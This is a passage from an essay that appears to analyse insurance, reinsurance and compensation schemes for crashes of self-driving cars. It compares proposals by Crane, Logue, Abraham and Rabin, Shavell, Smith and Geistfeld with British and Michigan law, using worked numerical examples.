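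Reinsurance helps with the sudden loss, because a reinsurer spreads its share among unrelated risks around the world. Reinsurers held roughly $700 billion of capital in the mid-2020s, so a $50 million crash would use less than 0.01 percent of it. A faulty software update could do far more damage, because it could affect every car of one model in the same week. But even 100,000 crashes at $60,000 each would cost $6 billion, and insurers and reinsurers have paid several times that for a single hurricane. Crane and colleagues were right that the industry is big enough to carry these risks in the long run, though estimating how often they will happen is harder.

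### Attacks by hackers

An insurer can use past failures to estimate how often brakes will fail, but hackers choose when to attack and change their methods as defenses improve. The insurer also cannot be sure who will have to pay.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1 percent chance each year of an attack that causes $1 billion in insured losses. The expected cost is $10 million a year. If courts are equally likely to put the loss on the manufacturer or leave it with the victims, the manufacturers' insurers and the victims' own insurers each have an expected cost of $5 million a year. But each group has to be ready to pay the full $1 billion, and setting aside that much capital is expensive. Their combined premiums could therefore be higher than if everyone knew in advance who would pay. A clear legal rule assigning the loss to either side might lower premiums without any public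 money.

### Whether insurers need public help

Crane and colleagues thought product liability insurers, unlike insurers of terrorism or earthquake risks, could manage without subsidies, even if a special compensation scheme replaced lawsuits. Their main comparison was with workers' compensation, which pays for injuries at work. They argued that employers can buy private insurance for it even though its payouts are "much larger than any conceivable AV-related payouts" and no state or federal program reinsures it.

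The point about payouts is too strong. Workers' compensation pays roughly $60 billion a year in the United States, while insurers of private cars pay more than $200 billion. If self-driving cars did all the driving and cut car insurance payouts by 80 percent, about $40 billion a year would remain, still about two-thirds of what workers' compensation pays. Comparing it with car insurance itself is more reassuring, since private insurers already pay several times that amount for crashes each year.

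The statement about reinsurance is wrong. In 1979 Minnesota created the Workers' Compensation Reinsurance Association, which every workers' compensation insurer in the state must join. It pays the part of very large claims above a set amount. Similarly, Michigan's Catastrophic Claims Association reimburses car insurers for the largest PIP medical claims. Insurers fund both associations and pass the cost on to their customers, so neither is a taxpayer subsidy. Still, both states decided not to leave the largest claims entirely to private reinsurers. The federal government also shares workers' compensation losses from major terrorist attacks, under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002.

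Crane and colleagues reject subsidies, but sixty pages later they cite that act and suggest that a similar government backstop might protect companies that take part in a connected-vehicle system, because the losses from a cyberattack could be as large and uncertain as those from terrorism. One such company might manage the digital credentials that let each car verify the messages it receives from others.

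The two passages are consistent only if the first excludes hacking. The survey's conclusion supports that reading, since Crane, Logue and Pilz write there that insurers can price "most" product liability risks and that cyberattacks are probably the hardest to quantify. But the first passage does not state this exception. If courts held manufacturers responsible for hacked cars, product liability insurers would have to cover the losses, though according to the first passage they need no help.

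Crane and colleagues propose the backstop as one of several ways to encourage companies to join a system that largely benefits other road users. A government might offer the backstop even if private insurance were available, just as it gives tax credits to people who could afford an electric car without them.

Ordinary crashes give little reason for public reinsurance. Waymo has driven 271 million miles without it, although its parent company, Alphabet, is rich enough to pay many claims itself. Public reinsurance is easier to justify for attacks on the shared network, because a single breach could affect cars from many manufacturers at once.

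## Choosing a scheme to compensate victims

Crane, Logue and Pilz mention two ways to replace the lawsuits that crash victims would otherwise have to bring. Carmakers, parts suppliers, sensor makers and perhaps software companies could agree by contract to pay for all crashes involving autonomous and connected vehicles. Or legislators could impose that duty by statute, on the model of workers' compensation or the federal program for people injured by vaccines.

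Crane, Logue and Pilz did not design either scheme or endorse one. The survey's part on tort law refers to an earlier discussion of alternatives, but that discussion is one paragraph, mainly about whether private insurers could cover the cost. As they expected, Congress has not passed such a statute since.

A contract among companies could not take away Ben's right to sue, because he never signed it. The company with the safest cars would also have little reason to join if all the companies shared the costs equally. A statute avoids both problems, but its effect on safety depends on how it raises the money. Under workers' compensation, an employer's premium usually depends in part on its own injury record. The vaccine program is funded by a flat tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, so a manufacturer pays no less for making a safer vaccine. Under a flat tax on self-driving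 cars, a company would likewise pay no less for making safer cars.

### No-fault paid for by drivers or by manufacturers

Ben doesn't have to prove fault under either Michigan's existing no-fault system or enterprise liability. Under no-fault, his own insurer pays him, and drivers fund the payments through their premiums. Under enterprise liability, the manufacturer pays him and includes the cost in the price of the car. This gives the manufacturer more reason to prevent crashes than it has under no-fault.

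Abraham and Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, explain why charging the owner of a driverless car would do little for safety. The owner doesn't control the driving, so premiums could improve safety only by influencing which car people buy. Buyers would have to get insurance quotes for several models and take the difference into account. The manufacturer would then have to work out how many sales it had lost to higher premiums and redesign the car in response. Charging the manufacturer for crashes would encourage safer design much more directly.

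### Logue's 2019 proposal

In *Should Automakers Be Responsible for Accidents?*, published in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, Logue (2019), who co-wrote the survey, proposed making carmakers pay for every crash arising from the use of their cars. His scheme would replace product liability for cars, negligence claims against drivers and the state no-fault systems. A victim would have to prove only that the harm "arose out of the use of" the company's vehicle.

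The scheme would cover every car sold after the law took effect, including cars driven by humans. If Ann ran a red light in an ordinary new car and broke Ben's leg, a carmaker would owe him the $60,000. In his outline, Logue doesn't specify which carmaker would pay when cars of different makes collide.

Compensation would "probably" cover only medical bills, lost income and property damage. Logue points out that people rarely buy insurance against pain and suffering, and that other compensation schemes commonly exclude it as a political compromise. But he cites estimates that pain and suffering amounts to more than twice the economic losses. By those estimates, carmakers would pay for less than a third of the total harm, which weakens his claim that the scheme would give them the right incentive to prevent it.

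Much of Logue's case rests on the failings of the current system. To decide whether a design is defective, a court has to compare the costs and benefits of alternatives, and he doubts that judges and juries do this well. A carmaker that can't predict the result may spend too much on features that would impress a jury, or may copy the rest of the industry. If it had to pay for every crash, whether or not the design was defective, it would gain by adding any feature that saved more in crash costs than it cost to build.

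Drivers respond weakly to liability too. Most don't know the legal rules in detail and probably underestimate how much texting adds to the risk of their driving. Car insurers know far more, and some can now track braking and speed, but they pay for only a fraction of crash losses. Health and disability insurers cover much of the rest, and they don't adjust their premiums for how people drive.

One objection is that a reckless driver and a careful one would pay the same price for a car. Logue expects carmakers to solve this by passing much of the risk to car insurers, which can charge the two drivers differently. Some carmakers might lease cars instead of selling them, so they could take a car back from a driver no insurer would cover.

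The scheme would also make safer cars cheaper relative to other cars, without a government subsidy. To use invented figures, if an ordinary car could be expected to cause $10,000 of economic losses over its life and a driverless car $2,000, the driverless car would gain an $8,000 price advantage.

Logue calls his proposal a rough outline and concedes several problems. He doesn't know whether the carmaker's responsibility should last for the life of the car or for a fixed period such as 10 years. The average car on American roads is more than 12 years old, so a 10-year limit would exclude many crashes from the scheme. If the law exempted cars already on the road, they would be cheaper than new ones whose price included crash costs, and people might keep them longer. Higher prices would also hurt poorer families who need a car to get to work. Logue has no worked-out answer to these problems,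 and says researchers would first have to test whether the safety benefits are real.

### The 1990 argument about health insurance

Hanson and Logue had made the point about health insurers almost thirty years earlier, in *The First-Party Insurance Externality* (1990). They argued that insurers covering people's own losses rarely adjust premiums for which products people buy, how many they buy or how carefully they use them. Suppose Ben gives up the bus for a motorcycle, and his expected medical costs rise by $500 a year. If his health premium stays the same, the insurer's other customers pay the $500, and Ben has no financial reason to consider it. Under enterprise liability, the motorcycle's price would include the added medical costs.

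Hanson and Logue wanted manufacturers to pay even when the consumer had been careless, but not for injuries that health insurance excluded, such as suicide. They also wanted the payments to cover non-financial harm.

Hanson and Logue wrote that the problem affected every kind of first-party insurance except, "perhaps", car insurance, where premiums do depend on the driver and the vehicle. They said other scholars had missed the problem by treating car insurance as typical. In his 2019 article, Logue addresses this exception by looking at who pays the hospital. If health insurance pays most of the bill for Ben's leg, accurate car insurance prices don't help much.

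### Logue's 2026 version

Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, a paper dated March 2, 2026, extends the argument from cars to other AI systems that can injure people, such as medical AI and robots. He sets three conditions for enterprise liability:

- The company can prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else who would respond to having to pay.
- Consumers won't respond, because they misjudge risks and because their health and disability insurers don't charge them more for using a risky product.
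- The harm that remains is insurable, meaning that losses strike people separately instead of all at once.

Financial advice does not meet the third condition because a market crash hits every client at once. Logue would instead hold AI financial advisers to existing legal principles, including a heightened duty of care, a duty of loyalty to the client, and liability without proof of fault when they fail to carry out a task properly.

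For physical injuries, he sketches a federal statute modeled on workers' compensation. Officials would decide claims instead of juries, and victims could no longer sue under state law for the harms the statute covered. Payments would follow a schedule that included nonpecuniary harm such as pain and suffering. That reverses his tentative 2019 position and is closer to the one he took with Hanson in 1990.

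The new statute would cover only injuries from AI, whereas the 2019 scheme covered Ann's ordinary car, although Logue says the three conditions could apply to any product. But more kinds of companies would pay, because the statute covers those that run AI systems, such as a robotaxi operator that buys its cars from someone else, as well as those that make them. Logue adds that courts could use the conditions to move toward enterprise liability case by case, without waiting for Congress.

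Ordinary crashes easily meet the insurability condition. But a hacker who disabled every car of one model on the same afternoon would cause many losses at once, as a market crash does. The condition is therefore least likely to hold for hacking, the risk that the survey considered hardest to price. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), however, predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that fears about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted.

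### A fund for driverless cars

Kenneth Abraham of the University of Virginia and Robert Rabin of Stanford worked out their scheme in much more detail than Logue did. Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility, as they call it, would cover cars at Levels 4 and 5 on the engineers' automation scale, which need no human to take over. They exclude Level 3 because every claim could turn into an argument about whether the human or the computer had been driving.

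The scheme would begin only when such cars made up 25 percent of all registered vehicles. The United States has nearly 300 million registered vehicles, so the threshold would be more than 70 million cars, while Waymo's fleet numbers in the thousands. Until then, Ben would have to rely on existing law.

Once it began, a federal fund would pay:

| Loss | Payment |
|---|---|
| Medical costs | No upper limit, but the victim pays a small share |
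| Lost wages | Up to $1 million |
| Permanent or long-term injury | Up to $500,000, according to a schedule |
| Death | Up to $1 million to the heirs |
| Property damage | Nothing |

Manufacturers would pay into the fund according to market share at first, and later according to the claims involving their own cars. The owner's car insurer would handle the paperwork for a commission, as private insurers already do for federal flood insurance. Ben would get nearly all of his $60,000 without hiring an expert on driving software. In return, he would lose the right to sue the manufacturer, except for punitive damages where state law allowed them.

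Ellen Bublick, reviewing a draft for the legal website Jotwell, admired how practical the plan was but found its central idea familiar. She also pointed out that snow, bad road design and faulty communication networks will still contribute to crashes when no human is driving. Someone will therefore have to decide when to attribute a crash to the car.

Abraham and Rabin try to limit such disputes by covering any injury "arising out of the operation" of the vehicle. But they would exclude a pedestrian who stepped directly in front of a car. If Ben had stepped off the curb two seconds before the car reached him, his lawyer would argue that a better car could have stopped, and the case would again require experts on driving software. Such cases should be a small minority, so the fund would still be a big improvement for most victims.

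### Paying the state instead of the victim

The Harvard economist Steven Shavell thinks that making manufacturers compensate victims would not make cars safer. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell (2019) imagines two driverless cars that collide and cause $25,000 of harm to the owner of each. The crash costs society $50,000, but with no liability each owner bears only $25,000. If each manufacturer has to compensate the other car's owner, it recovers the expected cost from its own customer through a fee per mile. Each customer is then compensated for their own $25,000 loss but pays fees to cover the other owner's, so a crash still costs each of them $25,000.

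Let *x* be what an owner spends on safety, *p(x)* the chance of a crash, and *h* the harm to each side. The owner chooses *x* to minimize *x + p(x)h*, but the best choice for society, given how safe the other cars are, minimizes *x + 2p(x)h*. Suppose that *h* is $25,000 and that a better sensor costs $400 and cuts the chance of a crash by one percentage point. The sensor reduces the owner's expected harm by $250 and society's by $500, so the owner won't buy it even though it would save society more than it costs. Owners also drive too much, because they bear only their own side's harm.

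Shavell proposes making each manufacturer pay the $25,000 to the state. The customer would then pay for $25,000 of harm in fees and bear another $25,000 of their own losses. The sensor would save its buyer $500, so the buyer would choose it.

The reasoning is correct for the crashes in Shavell's model, which all involve two driverless cars, but it doesn't apply when a car hits a pedestrian. If a car hits Ben while he is crossing the road, its owner may lose nothing, so without liability the owner has no financial reason to want a car that avoids pedestrians. Making the manufacturer compensate Ben would change that.

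Health insurance also weakens the result. Shavell assumes that owners bear their own losses when there is no liability, but an owner whose health insurer pays the hospital bears much less than $25,000. Manufacturer liability would then add a cost that the owner had been able to ignore, as Hanson and Logue argued. A rule that sends the money to the state is a way of preventing crashes, but it leaves victims to rely on their own insurance, so Ben would still need some other scheme to pay for his leg.

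### Keeping ordinary product liability

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, saw less need for a new system. In *Automated Driving and Product Liability* (2017), he concluded that existing law was "probably compatible" with self-driving cars. Like Crane and colleagues, he expected total crash costs to fall and the industry to pay a bigger share of them.

Smith also estimated that if computers did all the driving and halved the cost of crashes, product liability would cost very roughly eight cents a mile. About four of those cents would replace what drivers already paid for liability insurance. The extra four cents would come to $480 a year for someone who drove 12,000 miles. The cost of fuel had varied between eight and eighteen cents a mile since 1990, with little effect on how much people drove.

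Smith thought that the promises from Volvo, Google and Mercedes to accept liability mostly restated existing law, but they did suggest that the companies could bear that liability. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are stronger evidence of this.

This addresses the worry that lawsuits would keep self-driving cars off the road, but it does little for a victim who can't afford to prove a defect. Smith himself wrote that moving from driver negligence to product liability would improve compensation only if victims could recover more of their costs, and Ben might well recover less.

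### Paying twice for the same injury

The most serious economic objection to strict enterprise liability is that it would greatly increase duplicate insurance coverage. Mark Geistfeld of New York University is the reporter, or lead drafter, of the project on civil liability for AI at the American Law Institute, whose *Restatements* many courts follow. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) points out that liability insurance often pays for injuries that the victim's health insurance already covers, and that consumers pay for both through product prices and health premiums. He argues that increasing this overlap could leave consumers worse off even if strict enterprise liability made products safer.

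Suppose that Ben has a worse injury that costs him $100,000, and his health insurance covers $70,000 of it. The result depends on what the law does about the overlap:

| Rule | Health insurer's final cost | Manufacturer's cost | Ben receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manufacturer liability | $70,000 | $0 | $70,000 |
| Both pay in full | $70,000 | $100,000 | $170,000 |
| Offset: manufacturer pays only the gap | $70,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 |
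| Reimbursement: manufacturer repays the health insurer | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Geistfeld's objection is strongest when both kinds of cover pay in full. If one car buyer in a thousand has such an injury, the two together cost each buyer $170 to cover an average loss of $100. Few people would buy the extra $70 of insurance, so the new rule would have to prevent many injuries to be worth it.

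An offset removes the duplication but also most of the manufacturer's incentive to make cars safer. The manufacturer pays only $30,000 of the cost of a $100,000 injury, and a health insurer that doesn't charge people more for riskier cars pays the other $70,000.

Reimbursement works better, because the manufacturer faces the full cost and nobody pays Ben twice. Hanson and Logue gave this answer in 1990, after some readers of their drafts raised the same worry. They argued that if health insurers could recover their money, health premiums would fall to match. Abraham and Rabin's proposed fund would also repay health insurers.

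Reimbursement adds administrative costs, though, because two organizations have to process the same hospital bill. If the second charges 10 percent to do so, the $70,000 repayment costs another $7,000. Health insurers would also spread their savings over all their customers, including those who don't own a car, so car buyers would not get back everything they paid in higher prices. Logue would regard that as an advantage, since it makes car buyers pay for the harm cars do. Reimbursement therefore answers most of the objection, but a statute without it would be a bad deal for people with good health insurance.

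Under Geistfeld's proposal for self-driving cars, as Abraham and Rabin describe it, a manufacturer would be protected from design-defect claims if tests before sale showed that its car was at least twice as safe as conventional ones and it had warned buyers of the remaining risks. Abraham and Rabin think this test is too easy to satisfy, because a chainsaw's guard can be badly designed even if the saw is twice as safe as one with no guard. Waymo would pass if its tests matched its record on the road, where it had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers. Ben would then have to find the missing $30,000 somewhere else.

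### Schemes already in law

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, by contrast, when an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer pays the victims, including the person in the driver's seat. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. The insurer can reduce the payment if the victim was partly to blame, and it can refuse to pay an owner who tampered with the software or knowingly skipped a safety-critical update.

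Ben would do well under this rule. He would have to show that the car had at least partly caused the crash, but he could leave the argument about defective software to the insurer and the carmaker, which can both afford it. The carmaker's position would hardly change, because it would still pay only if the insurer could prove a defect. Otherwise, the insurer would bear the cost and pass it on to car owners through their premiums. Logue would have the carmaker pay whether or not a defect could be proved.

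The rule has had little chance to work. It took effect in 2021 but applied only to models on a government list, which was still empty when Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. That act replaces the list with a system that authorizes self-driving cars and makes a company responsible for how each one drives. In June 2025 the government planned to allow small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026 and to bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, drivers could not yet buy an authorized self-driving car in late 2026.

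Congress has passed nothing similar. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let injured people sue AI developers in federal court, and its definition of AI seems broad enough to include driving software. But plaintiffs would still have to prove something like a defective design or an inadequate warning. In California, a law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, but it doesn't cover who pays after a crash.

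Michigan went further in December 2016, a few months before the survey appeared in print. A carmaker that runs its own self-driving fleet under a special state program must assume liability for each crash in which the driving system is at fault. Someone still has to establish that fault. The duty is also subject to the state's no-fault insurance law, so Ben would normally claim on his own PIP cover first.
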